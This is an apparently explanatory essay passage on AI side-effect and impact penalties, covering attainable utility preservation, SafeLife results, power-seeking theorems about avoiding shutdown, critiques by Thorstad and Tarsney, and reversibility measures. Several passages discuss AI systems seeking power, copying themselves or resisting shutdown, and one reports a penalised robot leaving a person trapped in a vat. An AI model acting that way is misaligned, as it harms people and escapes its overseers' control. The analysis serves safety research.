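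For example, suppose a robot can quickly reach any of 20 states and stay there, and some action would put 10 of them permanently out of reach. Under a random reward function, each of the 20 states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the action has a 50% chance of making the best state unreachable. With five independent reward functions, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is 31/32, or about 97%.

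The highest of 20 random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 20/21, and the highest of 10 averages 10/11, so attainable utility falls by about 4.5% on average. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the penalty is about 0.03. A two-step detour delays a task reward of 1, which lowers its value by less than 0.01, so even a penalty of 0.03 can be enough to make the robot take the detour, if the extra moves don't add large penalties.

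With a low discount factor, a robot's attainable utility depends mostly on the nearest few squares, so just moving around changes it a lot and incurs a heavy penalty. Turner and colleagues found that a discount factor of about 0.996 worked best in Options. The auxiliary values became too hard to learn when the factor was closer to 1.

An action that removes many possibilities is likely to make the robot less able to achieve most random goals. Whether it also sets back the owners' goal depends on how much that goal resembles the random ones.

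Turner told AXRP that in 2019 there was only an intuitive answer to why this should work. A dead agent can't pursue any goal, and a faster one can pursue most goals better. Turner's later theoretical work grew out of that question. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that in a range of environments, staying on and keeping options open is best for most reward functions. This supports the correlation well in the case of shutdown, which removes nearly all options at once. It gives less support in the case of a vase, because breaking one may matter a great deal to its owner but affect very few random goals.

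### A larger test in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved from the gridworlds, which had a few dozen states each, to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The player earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which don't affect the task reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the player.

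The experimenters could not give each of billions of states its own random reward, because the player could never have learned how much of that reward it could achieve. Instead, they had the player move at random for 100,000 steps and record what it saw. They used these images to train an encoder, a neural network that compresses an image into very few numbers from which another network tries to rebuild it. This encoder produced a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward.

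The player spent the next million steps learning what it could achieve under this reward. For the remaining 3.9 million, it trained on the task with the penalty, while $\lambda$ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. At each step, the penalty compared acting with doing nothing, and it was not divided by a scale.

The table compares the results with those of a player trained by the same algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on the task reward alone:

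| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% of PPO's |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey patterns, yellow cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

These reductions are substantial for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. Turner and colleagues also tried penalising every cell that differed from its initial value. Agents trained this way caused fewer side effects in two of the tasks but usually earned less reward, and they usually earned none when yellow cells appeared at random.

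Part of the reason is that attainable utility preservation charges little for changes the player can easily reverse. If the player can get from one state to another and back in at most $k$ steps each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then no attainable utility can differ between the two states by more than

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}.$$

SafeLife uses a discount of 0.97, so when two states are five steps apart in each direction, the difference is at most 4.7 out of a possible 33. The player could therefore push a crate aside and return it later with little penalty, whereas the cell-by-cell penalty applied for as long as the crate was out of place.

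The "single random reward function" was not completely random, because the encoder that produced it had learned from thousands of images which features of the game tend to vary. The experimenters also tried a cruder reward, a random weighting of a blurred version of the screen. It cut side effects by 48% in the task with yellow cells but only slightly in the others. The encoder was given no information about what people value in SafeLife, but it did supply a way to describe the world. In the gridworlds, the list of states supplied that description for the rewards drawn uniformly at random.

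Adding more auxiliary functions reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife, four or eight did worse than one. The correlation explanation doesn't easily account for the SafeLife result, because it implies that extra goals should do no harm. Turner and colleagues found that rewards based on richer encodings were harder to learn, so bad estimates may be the cause, but they left the question open. They also suspected that the penalty was helping the player learn the task, since the player with the penalty sometimes earned more reward than the player without it. If so, some of the benefit may have had little to do with preserving options.

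Performance also depended on $\lambda$ and on how much the player had to learn. When the final $\lambda$ rose much above 0.5, the player stopped moving. The results in the table come from worlds the player had trained in, eight at a time. Side effects tended to increase with more worlds, but in every case even the method's worst settings caused fewer side effects than PPO.

### Later uses and Turner's change of mind

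Researchers have recently used the method as one component of larger systems, usually with something added to the random goals. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, based their test on a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashes a water vat to save a child inside. In one layout, a vat with a person in it stands on the shortest route to the robot's goal. These are the averages over the last 100 training episodes:

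| Robot trained on | Vats left intact | People rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Task reward and side-effect penalty | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Task reward, penalty and empathy term | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The first robot rescued people by accident, because it smashed whatever was in its way. With a penalty that used random rewards and a comparison with doing nothing, the robot left the vat intact and the person inside, because leaving someone in a vat has no impact when measured against inaction. The empathy term fixed this by having the robot judge the other person's situation using its own learned values, which contain much more information than a random goal.

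Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks a version of the penalty fourth of five objectives, below deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch and telling the truth, and above the task itself. The robot is uncertain about the state of the world, so the penalty compares its expectations before and after it acts. The proofs don't depend on a particular set of auxiliary functions, and one of Nayebi's examples, whether the off-switch still works, is chosen deliberately rather than at random. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace attainable utilities with scores from any collection of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjust $\lambda$ as failures occur. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the options in the original method are the agent's own, and bases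 its constraint instead on harm to the people the agent looks after.

Turner's view of the problem also changed. The 2022 thesis describes side effects as a game in which a person tells the AI its objective only after the AI has begun to act. The AI's best strategy is to maximise its expected performance over the plausible objectives. This is close to Arrow's ranking of menus by expected indirect utility, and it requires someone to specify which objectives are plausible and how likely each one is.

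Later that year, Turner rejected an assumption behind the approach, that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward is better understood as something that shapes a network during training. An agent that has earned reward for eating pizza might come to want pizza rather than reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes and agrees with the essay's further claim that reward is "not best understood as being a kind of utility function", because it doesn't express how good outcomes are.

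In 2023 Turner added that the argument concerns one family of training methods, which includes PPO. It therefore applies to the SafeLife agents but not to the gridworld planners, which searched explicitly for the behaviour with the highest adjusted reward. The SafeLife agents did disturb fewer green cells, whatever goals they had learned. But training a network with a penalty for lost options doesn't guarantee that it will try to keep options open in situations unlike those it trained on.

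## What choosing goals at random assumes

Random goals worked well in the gridworlds, but drawing them still requires assumptions about what people want. The designer first has to decide what the goals can be about and how likely each one is. A very small example shows how much depends on those decisions.

Suppose a warehouse robot will finish its shift in one of three places and stay there: loading bay $a$, loading bay $b$ or the yard, $c$. To choose a goal at random, we draw each place's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If we ignore the journey and count reward per step, the robot's attainable utility under a goal is the highest reward among the places it can still reach.

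The chance that $n$ independent rewards all fall below $x$ is $x^n$, so the expected highest reward is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

If each place's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average attainable utility is 1/2 for a menu of one place, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. It depends only on the number of places, so $\{a,b\}$ ranks above $\{c\}$. Independent draws from any other distribution would give the same order, as long as every place uses the same distribution and the rewards vary.

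The formula averages over every possible goal, while a real designer draws only a few. A designer who drew just one random goal would have a one in three chance of drawing one that ranks the yard above both bays by reward.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use the same kind of average to define an agent's power. For a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions, the power of a state $s$ is

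$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescales the rest so that a long future doesn't make the number infinite. For a robot one step from its final place, the result is again the expected highest reward.

### Listing the yard as three places

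In the 2019 gridworlds, every square was a separate state. Suppose each bay fills one square, the yard fills three, and the robot can park on any of them. The yard now counts as three states, with an expected highest reward of 3/4. It therefore ranks above the two bays together, which have 2/3, even though neither the warehouse nor its owners' wishes have changed.

The designer can undo the reversal by giving the three squares the same reward in every draw. The yard is then worth 1/2 again, however many squares it has. The correlations between rewards therefore determine what counts as a separate option.

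Reward distributions can also express degrees of similarity. If the three squares share one reward in a fraction $q$ of the draws and have independent rewards in the rest, the yard is worth $3/4-q/4$ on average and ranks above the bays only if $q$ is below 1/3. This avoids the contradictions that van Hees found when trying to rank menus by pairwise distances, because every menu gets a single number. But to choose $q$, the designer has to judge how often someone who cares where the robot parks would care about the exact square.

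Splitting a state raises its value only if the robot can choose between the parts. If the yard's three states were sun, rain and snow, the reward for a robot sent there would depend on the weather and still average 1/2. So the method doesn't count differences the robot can't control as options, and this restriction doesn't come from anyone's preferences. But it is too weak, because a robot can control many things that nobody cares about, such as which way it faces when it parks.

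### What the penalty protects

The penalty in attainable utility preservation doesn't compare these averages, because it adds up the changes under each goal separately. Suppose the robot could reach the places in $A$ if it did nothing and can reach those in $B$ after it acts. The difference between two numbers is twice the larger one minus both of them, so the average change per goal is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[\text{best of }A\cup B]-\mathbb{E}[\text{best of }A]-\mathbb{E}[\text{best of }B].$$

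With independent uniform rewards, this gives:

| Places within reach | Number of places | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $\{a,b\}$ becomes $\{a\}$ | 2 to 1 | 1/6 |
| $\{a\}$ becomes $\{a,b\}$ | 1 to 2 | 1/6 |
| $\{a\}$ becomes $\{c\}$ | 1 to 1 | 1/3 |
| $\{a,b\}$ becomes $\{c\}$ | 2 to 1 | 1/3 |

Moving from bay $a$ to the yard leaves the number of options unchanged, but it incurs twice the penalty for losing one of two bays. Attainable utility averaged over all goals stays at 1/2, but for individual goals it rises or falls by 1/3 on average. So the penalty protects the robot's ability to reach particular places, while a count of its options would miss the change. The penalty seems right for owners who need bay $a$, since the yard is no use to them.

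The protection weakens quickly as the number of places grows. If the robot can reach twenty places and an action replaces all of them with twenty others, the average penalty is about 0.046, hardly more than the penalty for losing ten of the original twenty with no replacement. When the goal is random, the best of any twenty places is usually almost as good as the best of any other twenty. The method therefore treats one large collection of options as a fairly good substitute for another, though owners who keep something irreplaceable in one of the original places would disagree.

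The list of states affects the penalty as well as the ranking. Suppose the robot can reach bay $a$ and the yard, and an action would permanently lock one of them:

| Action | Penalty if the yard is one state | Penalty if the yard is three states |
|---|---|---|
| Lock bay $a$ | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Lock the yard | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Listing the squares separately makes the penalty for losing the yard six times the penalty for losing the bay. The scale and $\lambda$ don't change that ratio, because both actions start from the same state.

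### The designer's choices

Some of the designer's choices amount to claims about what people want or might want, and others don't.

The list of states determines which differences a goal can be about and how much weight each part of the warehouse gets, but it is not itself a claim about preferences. A designer could copy it from the robot's sensors without thinking about people. The list contains preference information if the designer merges the three squares because nobody cares which one the robot uses, but not if the designer merges them to save memory, even though the robot will behave in exactly the same way in both cases.

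The distribution of rewards describes the preferences of imaginary people. Each draw is a possible utility function, and the distribution determines how often each one comes up. Independent uniform rewards represent someone for whom the yard and each of the two bays are equally likely to be the favorite, and whose liking for one place is unrelated to their liking for another. The designer may have no evidence that such a person exists.

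Even when the reward at every place has the same distribution, its shape affects which actions get the largest penalties. Suppose the robot can reach four places and might either lose three of them or gain access to ninety-six more. With uniform rewards, the penalty is 0.30 for the loss and 0.19 for the gain. An exponential distribution with mean 1 makes most rewards small and a few very large. The expected highest of $n$ rewards is then $1+1/2+\dots+1/n$, so the penalties are 1.08 for the loss and 3.10 for the gain. Both distributions rank menus by their number of places, but switching from one to the other changes which action has the larger penalty.

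The range of the rewards is also preference information. If the designer draws the reward for bay $a$ from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 1, then bay $a$ alone is worth 1 on average and ranks above $\{b,c\}$, which is worth 2/3. The designer has assumed that bay $a$ may matter more than the other places. Using equal ranges is also an assumption, that no place can matter more than any other.

Turner and colleagues suggest reading the multiplier $\lambda$ loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the robot's task reward might be. That belief is about the quality of the instructions, and $\lambda$ doesn't compare one outcome with another. But to form the belief, someone would need to know at least a little about what the owners want.

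The discount determines how much distant options count. If the robot is in bay $a$ and the yard is ten steps away, with no reward on the journey, losing access to the yard counts as a loss of about 0.15 at a discount of 0.996 and only 0.02 at 0.9. A designer could base the discount on how long the owners are willing to wait, in which case it would contain information about their preferences. In the gridworld experiments, it was a technical setting that Turner and colleagues tested for its effect on the robot's performance.

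Finally, the designer has to choose a default action for the robot to compare its other actions with. Suppose the yard gate will swing shut unless the robot holds it. If the default is to stand still, holding the gate open lets the robot reach three places instead of two, and it receives a penalty of 1/12. If the default is to hold the gate, the robot receives the same penalty for letting it shut. The two outcomes are the same in both cases, but the default determines which one counts as the robot's doing. Krakovna told AXRP that toy worlds usually have a "do nothing" action, but that it is not so clear what doing nothing would be in the real world. The designer can choose a default without considering preferences, but choosing to hold the gate because people rely on the yard would involve them.

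Choosing goals at random uses no facts about the actual owners, but it still requires a set of candidate utility functions, with probabilities and a common scale. Arrow's ranking needs the same inputs.

### Shuffling the rewards

Turner and colleagues knew that their definition of power depends on the distribution over goals. If every goal in the distribution gives a reward of 1 for the yard and 0 for the bays, the yard offers more power than both bays together. They therefore looked for results that don't depend on choosing one distribution.

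Their method shuffles a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose the rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to assign them to $a$, $b$ and $c$. Four put the highest reward in one of the bays, and two put it in the yard. The same is true of any three different numbers, so most of the shuffles favor the bays whatever the original goal was, even if it was to reach the yard.

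The general proof pairs up the shufflings. Whenever a goal makes the yard strictly better than the bays, swapping the rewards of $a$ and $c$ makes the bays strictly better. Different goals remain different after the swap, so at least as many shufflings favour the bays as favour the yard. Turner and colleagues extend this argument from single places to patterns of behaviour over time. Suppose everything an agent could do from one state has a counterpart in a second state, once some states are relabelled. Then, for any distribution with bounded rewards, at least as many shufflings give the second state more power as give the first state more.

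The main application is to shutdown. Designers usually model a switched-off robot as stuck in one state forever, while a running robot can reach many. If an agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, shutdown is strictly best for at most half of the shufflings of any goal. A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthens this for a toy world, where avoiding shutdown is best for at least three quarters of the shufflings. The proportion grows with the number of alternatives, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

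These theorems require every shuffling of a goal to count equally, which is very close to anonymity, but they don't require uniform rewards or any other particular distribution. A goal that favours bay $a$ over the yard has a shuffled version that favours the yard over bay $a$ by the same amount, so the two places always tie when compared on their own, as anonymity requires. The remaining results then follow much as they do in Pattanaik and Xu's counting theorem, because any larger menu of places contains a relabelled copy of a smaller one.

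Shuffling the rewards also doesn't determine what counts as one option. If the yard counts as three squares, there are five states and 120 ways to assign five different rewards. The highest reward is in the yard in 72 of them and in the bays in 48, so most shufflings now favor the yard. The designer could require the three squares to have the same reward, but that rules out many of the shufflings. Someone has to decide which states belong together before deciding which shufflings to count.

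The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection on a larger scale. Suppose an agent can enter one of two small rooms or be shut down. Most shufflings favour the rooms. Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states, each a harmless mental activity such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is big enough, the same theorem implies that most shufflings favour Dreamland over the rooms.

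Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they accept the result, they must also accept that offering dangerous agents Dreamland is an easy way to keep them harmless. If they reply that any sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, they give up the assumption that allowed them to count states.

The theorems are still true. The first reply isn't absurd either, because an agent that cared about the difference between counting one sheep and counting another would have good reason to enter Dreamland. But the example shows that we need to know what kinds of difference an agent might care about before we can use the theorems to predict its behaviour. A designer who uses random goals to stand for the owners' goals needs to know the same about the owners.

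Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends treating the shufflings equally as a way to express ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no reason to think it assigns a given utility to one outcome rather than another. Tarsney also assumes that no utility function is ruled out and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, but makes no further assumptions about how utilities are distributed.

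This turns out to be too little information to rank every pair of situations. With three possible outcomes, one of Tarsney's examples offers a choice between two kinds of power. The agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other two equally likely, or it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. Here is the best that agents with different tastes can expect:

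| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and two at 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Independent uniform utilities, on average | 5/8 | 3/5 |

When the options are certain, we can rank menus by size just by treating every way of shuffling utilities among the outcomes equally. That isn't enough when the options involve chance, because we also need to know whether the agent is easy or hard to please, even if we are completely ignorant about which outcomes it likes. Assuming independent uniform utilities settles the choice in favour of ruling out an outcome, but Tarsney treats that as an extra assumption that ignorance alone doesn't justify.

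Some comparisons need no assumption about shuffling. If an agent could bring about any outcome with certainty, its options include all those of an agent in any other position, so no utility function ranks its position lower. Tarsney concludes that arguments about power are most informative for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, and that we may learn little from them about agents that face ordinary trade-offs.

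A further problem is that an actual agent or owner may not prefer what most shufflings of their goal favour. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives someone who prefers robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most shufflings favour some crime, but this doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some shufflings may be more likely than others in practice, and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Similarly, four of the six shufflings of the warehouse owners' preferences favour the bays, but that doesn't help the owners if they need the yard.

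### Can a measure ignore values and still be useful?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later worked with Turner on the power-seeking theorems, argued in a 2018 online exchange that it is hard for any measure of an AI's impact to be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan, and still let the AI do something useful. Shah didn't claim to have proved this, but wanted anyone proposing a measure to explain how it avoided the problem.

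The first two requirements are easy to satisfy on their own. If the maximum reward for a robot's task is 1, the designer can impose a penalty of 1.01 on every action except doing nothing. The robot will then always do nothing, so it will never cause a disaster, and the designer needs no information about human values.

Shah also imagined that people had regarded losing to a machine at the board game Go as a catastrophe. A measure that didn't account for this attitude would have allowed building AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, if doing so changed little else in the world. People don't think that losing at Go is catastrophic, but a measure that is independent of values can't depend on that.

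Suppose the warehouse robot's job requires it to close one of the two bays permanently, and the owners have something vital in one of them. A measure that treats the two bays alike gives closing $a$ and closing $b$ the same penalty. If the penalty is low enough for the robot to do the job, it may close the vital bay. If the penalty is high enough to prevent that, the robot can't close the other bay either, and the job never gets done. No value of $\lambda$ ensures that the robot closes the right bay, because the measure doesn't take into account which bay is vital.

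Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that she largely agreed with Shah, but she didn't think it mattered much if designers had to build preferences into the measure. She recognised the obvious objection that a designer who has to learn people's preferences anyway might as well teach the robot to pursue them directly. She was unsure whether an impact measure would be any easier, but thought it might at least be easier to inspect, because the part of the reward that discourages impact would be separate from the part that describes the task.

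Turner was less pessimistic. In the original exchange, Turner asked for an example of a real catastrophe with a low measured impact and said nobody had yet produced one. People had also declared other problems with impact measures impossible before someone solved them. Turner added that because people can switch a robot off when they dislike what it is doing, it has a reason to avoid actions they would disapprove of, and so it gets some information about values without the designer supplying any. Shah thought that this might help but that a measure relying heavily on it would no longer be independent of values.

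In a later, more specific reply, Turner argued that AI systems with the wrong goals tend to cause catastrophes because gaining power over people helps them achieve those goals. On this view, a penalty that removes the incentive to gain power also removes the main reason to cause a catastrophe, and the designer doesn't need to describe what people value. For example, an AI that makes paperclips under this penalty could improve the efficiency of its factory, but it would have no reason to copy itself or build hundreds of new factories.

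This reply uses a narrower idea of safety than Shah's. Closing the vital bay gives the robot no extra power, so a limit on power gains would not prevent it. Turner could fairly say that losing a loading bay isn't the kind of catastrophe the limit is meant to prevent. The limit might stop an AI from taking over the warehouse company even if it allowed much ordinary damage inside the warehouse.

Limiting an AI's power also requires measuring it, and averaging over random goals may measure it badly. Suppose a robot can already reach twenty places, and each place's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Being able to reach every place would raise the robot's average attainable utility by less than 0.05, because it can already do nearly as well as possible under most goals. The example ignores that a more powerful robot could also reach places sooner and more reliably. But the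 increase is small because the uniform draw assumes that the best of twenty options is usually almost as good as possible, which is a poor assumption for an AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips. Turner came to prefer penalizing the robot's ability to achieve its own goal, which doesn't require choosing goals at random.

Even if we could measure power well, the case for limiting an AI's power would still depend on human values. The designer has to believe that the outcomes people would find catastrophic mostly involve an AI gaining power over them, though the AI itself doesn't need to know what people want. That belief is plausible and much simpler than a full account of human values, but it would be false of the people in Shah's example, who dread losing at Go.

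Making the measure more precise does not remove this uncertainty. In the warehouse with one bay and a three-square yard, the calculation is well defined and every quantity has an exact value. The penalty is 0.05 for locking the bay and 0.057 for opening two new ones, because the method penalises gains as well as losses. If both actions help equally with the robot's task, any penalty large enough to stop the robot from locking the only place the owners need will also stop it from giving them two more bays. A designer could fix this by giving the bay more weight, but only after finding out that the owners need it.

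Turner also saw problems with limiting an AI's power even when the limit works. It would hold back a well-intentioned AI as much as a dangerous one, for instance if people wanted its help to stop another AI from taking over. And limits on individual systems might not prevent many of them from gradually moving the world out of human control. Turner was not very enthusiastic about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, and thought the research was most useful for clarifying ideas such as power and impact.

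## Reachability and reversibility as the measure

Instead of drawing random goals, a designer could ask the simpler question of whether the robot can undo each action. This looks like a question about physics. It doesn't mention anyone's preferences or seem to require a ranking of options.

On the usual definition, an action is reversible if the agent can get back to the state it was in before. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$ as

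$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this becomes the highest probability of ever getting there. With a lower $\gamma$, slow returns also count as partial losses. At 0.99, for example, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A penalty for irreversibility is then 1 minus the reachability of the earlier state.

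### Nothing goes back exactly

Taken literally, this definition makes every action irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can never get the afternoon back. Whether an act is irreversible therefore depends on how we describe it, and every act is irreversible when described in full detail. Daniel Filan raised the same problem on AXRP, noting that no robot could return every air molecule in a room to its earlier position.

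If only returning to exactly the same state counted, the robot would get the maximum penalty for everything, including standing still. The designer therefore needs a rule that sorts states into equivalent groups and accepts a return to any state in the original group. Choosing those groups is the same problem as deciding which options count as distinct, applied to states.

Robotics researchers routinely write such rules. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) call a state recoverable if the robot can get from it to a starting state suitable for its task. They test this differently for each task, for instance by checking whether a robot arm can reach a fallen object. An object on the floor beyond the arm's reach counts as lost, although a person could pick it up. When they put a shelf within reach just below the table's edge, the same fall became recoverable.

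The distinction matters for robots that must practise without anyone resetting the scene. As Shaik and Venkataraman moved the goal closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended in an irrecoverable state rose from 10% to 95%, but it stayed at zero with the shelf in place. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also reports that a method that estimates reversibility and rolls back bad moves reduced catastrophic failures and illegal actions by over 99% in two test environments.

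In the benchmark, the designer can tell from the task which differences between states matter. But a penalty for side effects has to cover things not mentioned in the task, so the designer has to get the equivalence rule from somewhere else.

### The bucket of water

*Reversible changes* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019) uses the bucket example to make this point. In the original version, a robot can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from that in the pool.

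If people care only about how much water is in the bucket, the robot can undo the kick by refilling it from the pool. If they need the exact balance of salts for an industrial process, undoing it takes a lot of work. And if the water came from a dead husband's last bath, his widow may care about those exact molecules, which the robot cannot recover.

The robot can't solve this by always avoiding the bucket, because people will sometimes need it to kick the bucket, for instance to reach a fire on the other side of the pool. Armstrong argues that almost any action would cause a huge and permanent loss under some utility function, so a robot that avoided all such losses would do nothing. Armstrong concludes that no measure of irreversibility can work without some information about human preferences.

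In the comments, Donald Hobson tried to write an equivalence rule without any value judgments. He proposed comparing states only on quantities that help to predict what happens next. In a shaken box of sand, the average speed of the grains helps with this, but a scrambled code computed from one atom's position does not. He also suggested giving more weight to differences that affect large amounts of energy. If someone is about to tip the bucket into a nuclear reactor that will explode unless the salts are right, this rule counts the change in salts as important without anyone having to specify that explosions are bad.

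The rule handles the industrial bucket but not the widow's, because her loss has no large physical consequences. It can also be too strict. Armstrong replies that someone who needs a liquid of any kind would be happy with purple-tinted alcohol, which is physically much less like the original water than pool water is.

Climate science has a more precise descriptive rule. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition for cases where emissions temporarily overshoot a target and engineers then remove the excess carbon. An aspect of the climate is reversible if its average state afterwards is within the natural variability of a world without the overshoot. Scientists can check this without knowing anyone's preferences, but someone still has to decide which aspects of the climate to check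 and how long to wait for them to recover. Buhr and colleagues reviewed 91 papers that made substantial use of these concepts and found that only a quarter defined them. They conclude that "irreversible", as environmental researchers use it, is partly descriptive and partly evaluative.

An equivalence rule, like the list of states for random goals, can be purely descriptive, and any way of sorting states into groups makes "reversible" well defined. Preferences come in when the designer claims that a robot following the rule will do no lasting harm, because that is true only if people are indifferent between the states in each group. A rule that treats all full buckets as the same gives a definite answer about the bathwater, but the widow would say that answer is wrong.

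Knowing which differences people care about still takes much less information than knowing how they rank the states. Suppose a designer has sorted the states into ten groups and knows that people care about the differences between groups, but doesn't know which groups they prefer. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten groups without ties, and the designer doesn't have to choose among them. Two people who disagree about whether a pool should be saltier can agree that adding salt changes it. Armstrong accepts that low impact requires some human preferences but says it doesn't require all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

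Grouping states helps less as the designer tries to protect more people, since two states belong in the same group only if nobody minds the difference between them. Adding the widow puts her bucket in a different group from every refilled one. If the designer allows for every possible person, each group shrinks to a single state and every action is irreversible again. Effective freedom had the same problem when we allowed every preference ordering.

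Krakovna told AXRP that she would want state descriptions to be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in what people value. A description might distinguish a green vase from a red one but ignore the positions of the molecules. She hoped that a household robot would learn suitable features from the tasks people gave it, though she had not tried this. Such features would also contain information about preferences, but that information would come from people's choice of tasks rather than from a list the designer wrote.

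A rule that allows small differences between states has a further problem, because those differences add up. If the robot may change the salt by up to 0.1 grams per litre, it can do so every day and change it by 3 grams per litre in a month, although each day's water is close enough to the previous day's. The designer can prevent this by comparing every state with a single earlier state, but then has to choose that state.

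### Relative reachability

Even with a good equivalence rule, a test of whether the robot can return to the original state doesn't measure how much it has lost. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no special precautions. The penalty for irreversibility is also the same whether a robot breaks one vase or a hundred. A robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette gets the full penalty for the first egg, so the penalty gives it no further reason to avoid other irreversible damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

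Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed to fix this, looks at every state instead of just the original one. If $s_t$ is the current state and $s'_t$ is the baseline, the penalty is

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

For each state $s$ in the list $\mathcal S$, we calculate how much harder it is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. We count states that have become easier to reach as zero, then average over the whole list.

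Suppose a crate stands in the middle of a room three squares wide and three squares long. The robot can push the crate but not pull it. From the middle, it can get the crate to any of the nine squares. Once the crate is against a wall, the robot can't get behind it to push it away, so it can only slide it along that wall. In a corner, the crate is stuck. With $\gamma = 1$ and the original position as the baseline, the penalties are:

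| Where the robot pushes the crate | Squares the crate can still reach | Penalty for irreversibility | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Against the middle of a wall | 3 | 1 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Into a corner | 1 | 1 | 8/9 = 0.89 |

Both moves are irreversible, but the corner is worse by relative reachability. Including the robot's own position in the state wouldn't change these numbers, because the robot can walk to any free square wherever the crate is.

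$R(x;y)$ is also the most reward an agent starting at $x$ could get under a reward function that gives 1 for reaching $y$ and 0 for anything else. Relative reachability therefore uses a single-goal reward function for each state and weights them all equally, much like the imaginary customers who each wanted one product. Krakovna and colleagues describe attainable utility as a generalisation of the method that allows other reward functions. Relative reachability avoids the random draw, but it makes an equally specific assumption about people, that each imaginary person wants one exact state and is indifferent among the others.

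Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often value some states much more than others. They suggest giving each state a weight and learning the weights from human feedback. Suppose the owners mainly want the crate in the top left corner, so the designer gives that square a weight of 10 and the other eight a weight of 1 each. The penalty for pushing the crate into that corner is 8/18, or 0.44, while the penalty for pushing it against the middle of the bottom wall is 15/18, or 0.83. With equal weights, the corner had the larger penalty. As in Kreps's formula, a larger weight can mean that the owners are more likely to want a state or that they want it more strongly.

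Equal weights can also give strange results when there are many objects. Suppose a state records which of a hundred vases are intact. Breaking one vase makes half of all the states unreachable, because the vase is intact in half of them. Breaking a second removes half of those that remain, so breaking $k$ vases gives a penalty of $1-1/2^k$:

| Vases broken | One goal for each state | One goal for each vase |
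|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 1 |

With one goal for each state, the penalty for breaking all the vases is less than twice the penalty for breaking one, and once a robot has broken ten, breaking more adds very little. The last column uses a hundred goals, each to have a particular vase intact, and the penalty rises by the same amount with each vase broken. The vases are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from what the designer imagines people might want.

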